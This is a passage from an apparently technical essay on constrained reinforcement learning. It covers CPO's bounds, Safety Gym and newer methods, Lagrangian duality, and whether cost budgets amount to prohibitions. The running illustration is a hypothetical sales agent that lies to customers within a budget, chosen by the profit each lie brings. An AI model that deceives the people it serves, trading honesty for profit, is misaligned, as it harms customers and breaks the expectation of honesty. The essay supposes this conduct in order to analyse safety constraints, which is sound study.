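$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value that the new policy's average cost advantage takes in any state. It measures how much the new policy could change the cost in the state where the change is largest.

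Suppose $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The square root is about 0.141 and $(1-\gamma)^2$ is 0.0001, so the bound allows the policy to exceed its budget by about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so every policy satisfies the bound and it guarantees nothing. Achiam and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 in their experiments, with budgets from 0.1 to 10. At that discount factor, the permitted excess is about 5,600 and the largest possible total is 200.

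The bound on the excess shrinks only with the square root of $\delta$. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the designers would have to make $\delta$ about two million times smaller, and learning would almost stop. In practice, $\varepsilon$ may be well below 1, since it shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one. But it is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent has never visited, so the designers cannot determine it from the data. The bound also assumes exact estimates, but real estimates always contain some error.

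Because these errors could push the agent over budget, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin. A second network predicted how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state soon, within 20 steps in most tasks, and CPO counted this probability as an additional cost. The agent therefore incurred a cost before it entered an unsafe state. In their experiments, the margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, but this result comes from particular tasks and does not follow from the theorem.

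### The first experiments

The 2017 experiments used three simulated robots: a point that moves on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earned reward for running around a wide circle, but each step outside a strip narrower than the circle incurred a cost of 1. The strip had no walls, so only the cost kept the robot inside. The Gather task used only the point and the ant. Each apple earned a reward of 10, and each bomb incurred a cost of 1. The budget was 0.1 for the point and 0.2 for the ant, so the point could hit an average of about one bomb every ten runs.

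CPO approximately kept to the budget in all five combinations of robot and task. For the point robot, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. The primal-dual method, which used the same restriction on the size of each update, usually ended within budget but often exceeded it during training. The clearest case was the ant in the Circle task. It stayed roughly within budget until around the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost shot up. The multiplier λ had been low because a clumsy ant could gain little reward by leaving the strip. When the ant could suddenly gain more, λ did not rise fast enough. The same could happen with any agent that picks up a new skill, because λ reflects only what the agent could do before.

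### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared the methods on Safety Gym, OpenAI's new set of 18 environments. Robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding clutter. The layout changed at the start of every run, so an agent could not memorise a safe route. The primal-dual methods did better than CPO. OpenAI described this as "overturning a previous result in the field", which came from a paper Achiam co-wrote.

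Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, offer two explanations for CPO's trouble. CPO relies on noisy estimates of the cost advantage, and the budget affects its updates only when the policy is already close to the limit. A policy may therefore move directly to the limit and overshoot it. The changing layouts in Safety Gym may also have made the estimates noisier than in the Circle task.

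Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safety. Yet they opened their paper with a stricter demand, that robots working with people "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring". A positive budget does not meet that demand. They mentioned alternatives, such as limiting the probability of a high total cost, but they argued mainly for keeping cost separate from reward, which doesn't settle what kind of limit to use.

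### Newer methods

Recent work has tried to fix problems in both families. CSPO, a method from Belouadah and colleagues, adds a temporary correction to primal-dual training. While the policy is over budget, CSPO raises the effective value of λ in proportion to the excess. The increase is smaller where cost responds steeply to changes in the policy, since a large correction there would overshoot. The correction disappears once the policy is within budget, so CSPO has the same solutions as the original constrained problem.

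C-TRPO, a method from Milosevic and colleagues, instead changes the divergence limit by adding a term to the divergence that becomes infinite as a policy's expected cost reaches the budget. Any policy at a finite distance from the current one is then within budget too, so if the first policy is safe and the calculations are exact, training never leaves the safe set. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the new policy's cost without having run it, so the policy can still go over budget. When it does, C-TRPO reduces cost until it is below 80% of the budget, then returns to increasing reward.

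Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods under a budget of 25 on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The table gives final costs for the four navigation tasks, with rewards in brackets. PPO-Lagrangian adds the λ update to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
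| PointGoal | 22.0 (21.8) | 26.9 (22.6) | 24.8 (19.3) | 23.7 (23.8) |
| PointButton | 24.1 (9.1) | 25.0 (7.0) | 28.9 (6.5) | 24.4 (10.2) |
| CarGoal | 26.8 (27.7) | 27.4 (26.7) | 28.3 (23.1) | 24.0 (27.1) |
| CarButton | 25.8 (0.5) | 33.3 (0.9) | 34.8 (0.7) | 23.4 (0.7) |

CPO and C-TRPO were each clearly over budget on three of these four tasks, while CSPO was within budget on all four. CSPO's inventors ran the comparison, with five training runs per task, and set its main parameter separately for navigation and locomotion, so its lead may be smaller on other tasks. Every method earned very little reward on CarButton, which means the robots had hardly learned that task.

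CSPO also came close to the limit, using between 94% and 98% of its cost budget on the navigation tasks. When violations help an agent earn reward, better enforcement produces an agent that uses nearly all of its budget.

C-TRPO's results in Belouadah and colleagues' tests look worse than those Milosevic and colleagues reported. Milosevic and colleagues tested it on four navigation and four locomotion tasks and found that, unlike CPO, it ended within budget overall. The way they combined the tasks may explain part of the difference, because low costs on some tasks can offset high costs on others, just as they can within a single policy. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, C-TRPO was within budget on all five locomotion tasks, where the robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. It was over budget on three of the nine tasks, but its average cost across all nine was 22.9, below the budget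 of 25.

### Costs during training

An agent's early mistakes matter if it learns on real customers or near real people, whereas in a simulator only its final policy matters. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended three measures: the final policy's reward, whether that policy meets its budget, and the average cost per step over all of training.

Milosevic and colleagues use a different measure for the training period, the cost regret. For a single budget, it adds up how far each policy was over the limit:

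$$\sum_{k} \max\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d,\; 0\big)$$

A policy that is under budget late in training can't offset one that was over budget earlier, because cost regret counts being under budget as zero. But cost regret leaves out every violation that the budget permits. If each policy in training had an expected cost of exactly 25, the cost regret would be zero, although the agent would have committed violations throughout. Ray and colleagues' average would include those violations.

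By this measure, C-TRPO did considerably better than the other methods that earned high rewards. One primal-dual method ended within budget but had a much higher cost regret, because its cost kept crossing the limit. P3O, which uses a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget, had the lowest regret, but it stayed far below the limit and earned less reward as a result.

Belouadah and colleagues measured how long agents took to get back within budget after exceeding it. They divided training into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps each. PPO-Lagrangian took between 5 and 26 epochs on average, depending on the task, and CSPO took between 2 and 8. In 26 epochs, the robot takes more than half a million steps. Faster recovery didn't always mean fewer epochs over budget. On CarButton, CSPO was over budget in 116 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 214, but on PointButton the counts were 104 for CSPO and 83 for PPO-Lagrangian.

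### Underestimated costs

An algorithm can also go over budget because it underestimates the policy's costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that this is a major cause of excess costs during training, and that errors in the cost estimates tend to be underestimates.

Suppose two actions each have a true expected cost of 10, but each estimate is independently off by 2, up or down with equal probability. An agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so on average the agent expects a cost of 9 and incurs 10, even though each estimate is right on average. The algorithm also uses its estimates for later states to calculate costs for earlier ones, so the error spreads. Actions that earn high rewards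 but break the budget can then appear to stay within it.

Gao and colleagues checked this by comparing estimated costs with the average over 1,000 runs of the same policy. Both CPO and a primal-dual method designed to reduce swings in λ consistently underestimated costs. Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to similar states. With MICE, the estimates came much closer to the true costs, and the agents exceeded the budget less often. Greater caution alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a constant, reward fell, and agents exceeded the budget more often with a constant of 5 than with a constant of 3.

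Gao and colleagues report "zero constraint violations throughout training" on four locomotion tasks. They mean that the average cost never exceeded the budget of 25, so a robot could break its speed limit many times in every run and still count as having zero violations.

MICE also has a theoretical bound, which is CPO's bound minus the expected total of the extra costs. This bound is tighter, but the large term remains. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, it would still guarantee nothing unless that total exceeded 1,300.

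Testing the finished agent helps, but the test result is an estimate too. A sales agent that lies to 6% of its customers is over its budget of 5%. In a test with 1,000 customers, it would lie to 60 on average, but in roughly one test out of ten it would lie to 50 or fewer and appear within budget. If the designers test many versions and release the highest-earning one that passes, they are more likely to pick one that passed by luck.

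Every estimate also depends on the conditions in which the algorithm collected its data. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied robots whose conditions changed during training, including a simulated running robot with a speed limit and a robot arm that had to do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. Every million steps, the running robot lost a front or back leg or got it back. Existing methods generally failed to both stay safe and retain what they had learned earlier. Coursey and colleagues chose soft constraints, which have to hold only on average. They point out that under a hard constraint, the agent must never forget how to behave safely.

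## Does a constrained problem turn back into a weighted sum?

Primal-dual training and CPO both update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost. Designers who set no budget and simply subtracted a fixed penalty for each lie would be maximising the same kind of sum. If setting a budget is equivalent to setting a fixed penalty, the CMDP offers nothing that a consequentialist could not already write down, and the agent lies whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Mathematicians have shown that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum can always match the reward earned by the best policy within the budget, but maximising that sum may not pick out that policy.

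### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian combines reward, cost and budget in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The agent pays λ for each unit of cost above the budget and receives λ for each unit below it. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy, then chooses λ to make $L$ as low as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower $L$ without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the agent with $J_r(\pi)$. An agent that prepares for this opponent is therefore solving the original constrained problem:

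$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, L(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; \max_{\pi:\;J_c(\pi)\le d} J_r(\pi)$$

The dual problem reverses the order. The opponent names λ first, and the agent then picks the best policy for that λ:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda), \qquad D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda)$$

Once λ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is the weighted sum $r - \lambda c$. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning methods can solve this problem.

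The dual value is never lower than the constrained value. Whatever λ the opponent names, the agent can still choose the best policy within budget, and for that policy $L$ is at least $J_r$. The difference between the two values is the duality gap. If the gap is zero and both problems have solutions, those solutions form a saddle point, a pair $(\pi^*,\lambda^*)$ such that

$$L(\pi,\lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi^*,\lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi^*,\lambda) \qquad \text{for every } \pi \text{ and every } \lambda \ge 0.$$

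The left inequality means that $\pi^*$ maximises the weighted sum at weight $\lambda^*$. The right one means that the opponent cannot lower $L$ by changing $\lambda$, which requires $\pi^*$ to stay within the budget and, unless $\lambda^*$ is zero, to use all of it.

### The price of a lie

For the sales agent, the Lagrangian separates into one term for each type of customer:

$$L = 0.02\,p_A(10-\lambda) + 0.1\,p_B(4-\lambda) + 0.88\,p_C(1-\lambda) + 0.05\,\lambda$$

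The agent lies to a type if the gain from lying is greater than λ. The table shows the result for several values of λ.

| λ | Agent lies to | Best reward minus λ × cost | λ × budget | Dual value $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 1.48 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 2 | Types A and B | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Type A, and type B or not | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | Type A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
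| 12 | Nobody | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The lowest dual value is 0.32, at λ = 4. The best policy within the budget also gains 0.32 per customer (32 per 100), so the duality gap is zero.

The multiplier is the extra reward per unit of extra budget. Here it is 4, the reward gained from a sixth lie per 100 customers. The multiplier falls as the budget grows. The first 0.02 of budget, which the agent uses on type A, adds 10 reward per unit, the next 0.10 adds 4, and the remaining 0.88 adds 1.

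*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that the multiplier $\lambda^*$ is finite if some policy is strictly feasible. A completely honest sales agent earns nothing and stays 0.05 below the budget, so its Lagrangian is $0.05\lambda^*$. At the saddle point no policy can have a Lagrangian above 0.32, so $\lambda^*$ is at most 0.32/0.05 = 6.4. The paper also shows that an agent can gain at most $\lambda^*$ times the excess by exceeding the budget. A sales agent that went over by 0.01 could earn at most 0.04 more than the best policy within the budget.

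The best policy trades honesty against profit at a rate of 4 units of profit per lie. The agent tells every lie that gains more than 4, tells no lie that gains less, and uses the rest of the budget on lies that gain exactly 4. The designers never specified this rate, but a budget that limits the agent's reward implies one. The budget therefore works differently from a prohibition such as Nozick's side constraints, which have no exchange rate because no amount of profit makes a violation permissible.

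### Why there is no gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero, as it is for the sales agent, in every discounted CMDP where rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy is strictly feasible.

The result is not obvious, because expected reward can be a nonlinear function of a policy's action probabilities. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it takes a certain risk twice in a row. A policy that always takes the risk earns 1, and a policy that never takes it earns 0. A policy that takes it with probability one half at each step earns only 0.25 on average, even though its probabilities are the average of the other two policies' probabilities. If the agent instead tosses a coin once, at the start, to choose which of the first two policies to follow, it earns 0.5 on average.

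Visit frequencies make this kind of averaging work in general. The visit frequency of a state and an action is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in that state taking that action:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\; a_t = a)$$

Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies. The CMDP therefore becomes a linear program:

$$\max_{\rho \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

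$$\text{and} \quad \sum_{a}\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ from $s'$ after action $a'$. The last condition ensures that the agent is in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. Given a solution, the designers recover the policy by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total frequency of state $s$. For the sales agent, the frequency of meeting a type B customer and lying is 0.03 and the total frequency of type B is 0.10, so the policy is to lie to 30% of type B customers.

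Paternain and colleagues use the same frequencies to prove the theorem, and they allow continuous ranges of states and actions. Their proof uses $V(d)$, the highest reward available with budget $d$. If we average the frequencies of the best policies for two budgets, some policy has exactly those average frequencies. Its reward is the average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two budgets. So $V$ at the average budget is at least as high as the average of the two values, which means $V$ is concave. The sales agent's $V$ has this shape, with slopes of 10, 4 and 1. By a standard theorem, the gap is zero if $V$ is concave and some policy is strictly feasible.

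A neural network cannot represent every possible policy, so a small gap may return. If the network can come within ε of any policy's action probabilities, Paternain and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most

$$(B_r + \lambda B_c)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest reward and cost per step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With both maxima at 1, λ = 4, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 5, out of a largest possible total of 100. They admit that most networks in use do not qualify, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

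They also tested the theorem on a grid where an agent could reach its goal by either of two bridges. The shortest route crossed the unsafe bridge, and the constraint required the agent to avoid it with 99% probability. When they found the best route for each λ exactly, the gap almost disappeared. It grew when they made the policy coarser by forcing the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike.

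The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. Some designers want a policy that keeps within budget under the worst of several possible sets. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that the proof then fails because the worst set may differ from one policy to the next, so averaging frequencies no longer works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works through an example with a transition probability known only to lie in some range. The gap in that example is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single number.

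### The right weight is not enough

Suppose the designers of the sales agent learn that the multiplier is 4, drop the budget, and train the agent to maximise profit minus 4 per lie. Lying to a type B customer raises profit by exactly 4, so the agent gets the same score whether or not it lies.

| Share of type B customers lied to | Expected cost | Expected reward | Reward minus 4 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
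| 0% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

At a weight of 4, policies with an expected cost from 0.02 to 0.12 all maximise the weighted sum. Those that lie to more than 30% of type B customers exceed the budget, and those that lie to fewer earn less than the budget allows. A slightly different weight would not help, because the agent lies to no type B customers when the weight is just above 4 and to all of them when it is just below.

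Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that maximising the weighted sum at the best multiplier, $\lambda^*$, is enough to solve a CMDP "the scalarization fallacy". Ordinary Markov decision processes have an optimal policy that never randomises, so he argues that if the belief were true, every solvable CMDP would have one too. Some CMDPs, including the sales agent's, do not.

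He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses among the three at random, Alice wins equally often whatever she plays, so Bob's strategy gives her no reason to randomise. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Similarly, at λ = 4 the sales agent does equally well whether it lies to every type B customer or to none. Lying to all of them is not part of a saddle point, because the opponent could then lower $L$ by raising λ.

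This indifference can also disrupt training. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent must choose the first action at least half the time but would earn more by never choosing it. The correct multiplier is 1, which makes the agent indifferent between the actions. When the policy changed quickly and the multiplier slowly, the policy kept swinging between always and never choosing the first action. When he reversed the speeds, the policy settled at one half, though slowly and with oscillations. He observed that nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that use two speeds had made the multiplier the slow one. His simulation has no noise and only one number to learn, and he had not seen a complete proof that reversing the speeds works in general. But the sales agent's policy swung in the same way during primal-dual training.

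A planner that is given all the probabilities can avoid the problem. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) describes an algorithm, CARL, that finds the best multiplier, then finds all the non-random policies that are optimal at that multiplier and calculates the mixture of them that solves the constrained problem. For the sales agent, it would find one policy that lies only to type A and another that lies to types A and B. Following the second policy with 30% of customers gives the right answer. However, the algorithm needs the budget again to calculate the 30%.

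### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The linear program shows why a budget can make randomising necessary. In a finite problem, the possible visit frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. A linear function over this solid always reaches its maximum at one or more corners, so a weighted sum never requires the agent to randomise. A budget cuts the solid with a plane, which creates new corners partway along the old edges. Each of these new corners is a mixture of the two policies at the ends of its edge.

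If the sales agent cannot randomise, it can earn at most 0.20 within its budget. The dual value stays at 0.32, because for every λ some deterministic policy maximises the weighted sum. So forbidding randomisation opens a duality gap of 0.12.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which no weight yields the constrained solution. The problem is to choose a single number $x$ between 0 and π/2 that minimises $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.6. The solution is the $x$ at which $\sin x = 0.6$ and $\cos x = 0.8$. But minimising $\cos x + w \sin x$ gives π/2 if the weight $w$ is below 1, 0 if it is above 1, and either end if it equals 1. The example doesn't contradict Paternain and colleagues, because it requires a single $x$. Choosing π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise would meet the limit on average and lower the average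 cosine from 0.8 to 0.4. Training one neural network by searching over its parameters is closer to choosing a single $x$, unless the network itself can produce the necessary randomness.

Randomising over whether to lie is harder to defend than randomising over routes. Szepesvári notes that randomising what a customer sees on a website raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers help only with reproducibility. Requiring a non-random policy can lower the reward and also makes the problem harder to compute. Szepesvári describes a result by Eugene Feinberg that even checking whether any non-random policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large problems.

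The probability of a lie also depends on facts unrelated to the customer who hears it. If type A made up 1% of customers and type C 89%, the sales agent would lie to 40% of type B customers instead of 30%, because type A would use up less of the budget. Szepesvári's main example has the same feature. An agent starts on either the left or the right. Moving from left to right earns it more reward but breaks a constraint, while starting on the right earns it credit toward that constraint. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, the best policy is to move in a quarter of those cases. If it always starts on the left, it is never allowed to move.

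### The monitoring problem

The sales agent has only one constraint, and a weighted sum can be even less informative when there are several. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that watches over two regions with a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at base. One optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives each of the three places a third of its time.

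To turn this into a weighted sum, the designers give the robot 1 point for each step at base and choose weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the regions. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at base, the most it can, but nothing makes it divide the other half evenly between the regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot moves to that region and stays there. The only remaining case that could help is $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$. Then every place earns the same and every policy is optimal, including one that never leaves the first region, so even the best weights don't determine what the robot should do.

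Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every policy that solves a constrained problem also maximises the weighted sum at the best multiplier. In the monitoring problem, every policy maximises that sum. The researchers expect such cases to be widespread, because unconstrained problems always have a non-random solution and constrained problems often don't.

To fix this, they keep adjusting the multipliers after training. The agent observes the multiplier as part of its state and learns a good policy for every possible value. In use, it follows the policy for the current multiplier, which rises when the constraint is violated and falls when it is met. In their test, the robot switched between always staying in the first region and always leaving it. Neither policy solves the problem on its own, but the time spent in that region averaged exactly one third. They prove that, over the long run,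 the agent's actual behaviour satisfies the constraints with probability one and earns close to the best possible reward.

The multiplier now records how far the agent has fallen short. A sales agent of this kind would lie to type B customers while its record was good and stop once its recent lies had pushed λ above 4. Whether a type B customer hears a lie would then depend on what the agent told earlier customers.

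*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) turns the constrained problem into one with a single fixed reward. It adds the running total of cost above the budget, $z$, to the state. The new reward at each step is the old reward minus the increase in a penalty function of $z$. The function is zero while the agent is under budget, curves upwards once it is over budget and eventually becomes a straight line. Both the lost reward and the excess cost over $T$ steps then grow roughly with the square root of $T$, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. The method shows that a single reward can replace a budget if it may depend on the past. But the penalty for a violation is not fixed, since the next lie carries no penalty while the agent is far enough under budget and a large one after a run of lies.

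### Rankings that no single reward reproduces

Szepesvári directed his argument at Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of a single reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) replied in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by working out which preferences such a sum can represent. Those preferences must satisfy five axioms, and constrained problems can violate at least two of them.

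Under the independence axiom, if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option in the same proportions does not reverse the preference. The sales agent's budget violates this axiom. Lying to types A and B has an expected cost of 0.12, which is over the budget of 0.05, so it ranks below lying only to type A. Suppose the agent instead follows one of these policies with a randomly chosen quarter of its customers and is honest with the rest. The expected costs fall to 0.03 and 0.005, both within budget, and lying to both types now ranks higher, with a reward of 0.15 against 0.05. A weighted sum of reward and cost could not produce this reversal, because mixing in the honest conversations would divide the difference between the two policies by four without changing its sign.

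The other axiom is continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference. A budget violates it. The best policy uses the whole budget, so adding a one-in-a-million chance of lying to everyone puts it over budget and ranks it below complete honesty. With a fixed weight, such a small chance would hardly matter, so in this respect a budget is stricter than any weighted sum.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that CMDPs do not always fit their account of goals. That could count against either CMDPs or the axioms, and a moral philosopher who accepts prohibitions may be willing to give up the continuity axiom. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined tasks with several objectives more broadly and found that a single reward that depends only on the current step cannot express most of them.

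### When the designers fix the weight in advance

The multiplier also depends on the environment. Suppose type A rises from 2% to 6% of the sales agent's customers, while type C falls from 88% to 84%. With a budget of 0.05, the agent now uses the whole budget on type A, lying to five of every six of them. Any small increase in the budget would also go to type A, so the multiplier rises from 4 to 10.

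| | Type A is 2% of customers | Type A is 6% of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.05: lies per 100 customers | 5 | 5 |
| Budget of 0.05: multiplier | 4 | 10 |
| Fixed weight of 5: lies per 100 customers | 2 | 6 |

An agent with a fixed weight of 5 lies to every type A customer and to nobody else. It told 2 lies per 100 customers before the change, well under the limit, and tells 6 afterwards, over the limit. It treats each type as it did before, whereas the budgeted agent stopped lying to type B because it met more type A customers. A designer who cares about the total number of lies will prefer the budget, but one who thinks similar customers deserve similar treatment may prefer the weight.

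In a realistic task, a suitable weight can be hard to find. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with fixed penalties for the ant in the Circle task, where leaving the strip incurs a cost. With a weight of 1, the ant maximised its reward but incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it minimised costs but never learned to earn any reward. Some weight in between might have worked, but the designers would have had to search for it with a full training run for each attempt.

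Ramirez and colleagues measured this difficulty on other machine learning problems. In one test, a classifier had to assign one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 values as learning rates for the multiplier in primal-dual training, and 15 of them brought the average to the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a weight that worked.

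Their broader argument is that budgets make designers more accountable. An auditor can check whether the finished model meets its budget, and anyone who relaxes the budget has to change a visible number. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept weights for mere preferences but recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements. Accountability is a good reason to prefer budgets to weights, but a requirement such as "at most five lies per 100 customers" can be non-negotiable and still allow some lies.

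### What the equivalence amounts to

Suppose rewards and costs are bounded, the transition probabilities are fixed, the agent may randomise, and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget $d$. Then there is a finite weight $\lambda^*$ at which the highest weighted sum, plus $\lambda^* d$, equals the highest reward within the budget. Every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the weighted sum at that weight.

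Conversely, and without further conditions, any policy that maximises the weighted sum at some weight also solves the constrained problem whose budget is that policy's own expected cost. This is because any policy that earned more reward at no greater cost would have a higher weighted sum. For example, lying to all type A and type B customers maximises profit minus 4 per lie, so it is also the best policy for a budget of 0.12.

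So the best policy within a budget is also a best policy for an agent that has no budget but loses a fixed amount of reward for each violation. This holds only for the best policy in one environment. A different mix of customers can change the penalty needed, and an agent that still uses the old penalty may exceed the budget. The result also requires a strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget. If no cost is negative, no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so the theorem does not cover a budget of zero, which is the one most like a prohibition.

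## Does a budget of zero amount to a prohibition?

With a budget of zero, the sales agent tells every customer the truth. More generally, in any CMDP where costs are never negative, an expected total cost of zero means the agent has no chance of committing a violation.

### Why an average of zero leaves no room

Let $C$ be the total discounted cost of a run, with a discount factor above zero. Violations add to $C$ and nothing subtracts from it. By Markov's inequality,

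$$\Pr(C \ge k) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k} \;=\; 0 \qquad \text{for every } k > 0.$$

Suppose costs are never negative and the total discounted cost $C$ has an expected value of zero. Then $C$ is zero with probability one. A violation with cost $c > 0$ at step $t$ would make $C$ at least $\gamma^t c$, which is positive, so violations have probability zero. Conversely, if violations have probability zero, the expected cost is zero. A zero limit on expected cost therefore permits exactly the same policies as an almost-sure constraint, which requires violations to have probability zero.

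Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define several kinds of limit, including limits on expected total cost, on the total cost of every run and on the cost of every step. These three differ when the limit is positive but coincide at zero if costs cannot be negative, an assumption that Wachi and colleagues flag as important for their theory. A limit on expected total cost can therefore permit violations only if the budget is positive or some costs are negative.

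A zero budget removes the other effects of averaging. The chatbot must refuse a request for help with poisoning even if it receives only one in a thousand. The sales agent can't lie when the auditor is away, and postponing a lie doesn't help, because discounting never reduces its cost to exactly zero. The size of the cost stops mattering too, so a white lie that costs 0.01 is ruled out just as a fraud that costs 100 is.

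*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that a zero-risk problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with some actions removed. The paper studies deterministic systems, where each action has only one possible outcome, and defines the "viability kernel" as the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. The agent may take any action that keeps it inside this set. The problem therefore has an optimal policy that never randomises and doesn't depend on how often each starting state occurs. With a budget of zero, the mix of customers doesn't affect how the sales agent treats each one, whereas with a budget of 0.05 its treatment of type B customers depended on how many type A customers it met.

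A budget of zero removes some of the agent's available actions. This is close to Nozick's description of a side constraint, in which a person chooses among the available acts that don't violate it. But some of the removed actions are harmless in themselves. A robot that drives off a shelf breaks only when it hits the floor, but a zero budget for breakages forbids it from crossing the edge.

### When every action carries a risk

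Suppose the sales agent has a 0.001 chance of making an accidental false statement to each customer, whatever it does, and the cost function assigns a cost of 1 to any false statement. Its expected cost is at least 0.001 per customer, so no policy meets a budget of zero. Even a careful agent has a 9.5% chance of making at least one false statement in a day of 100 customers. The constraint also gives the agent no reason to prefer a careful policy to lying to everyone, since both are infeasible. If the agent could avoid the risk by staying silent, silence would be its only feasible policy.

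The designers could raise the budget to allow for accidents, though the constraint counts accidental and deliberate falsehoods alike. A budget of exactly 0.001 would leave no room for deliberate lies, but the designers have to estimate the error rate. If they allow 0.002 to be safe, the agent can use the spare 0.001 to lie deliberately to about one customer in a thousand, and it will choose customers of type A.

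The designers could instead assign a cost only to deliberate lies. A zero budget is then feasible, because the agent can always choose not to lie, but it no longer protects customers against careless mistakes. The designers would also need a way to distinguish deliberate lies from mistakes.

Language models have this problem even without accidents in their environment. A typical model gives every possible response a positive probability. If any response is a violation, the model cannot meet a zero budget exactly unless the designers add a filter that blocks such responses.

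Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to noisy systems in which some policy can still avoid failure with certainty. If no policy can, they consider their definition of safety unsuitable and recommend a risk limit above zero.

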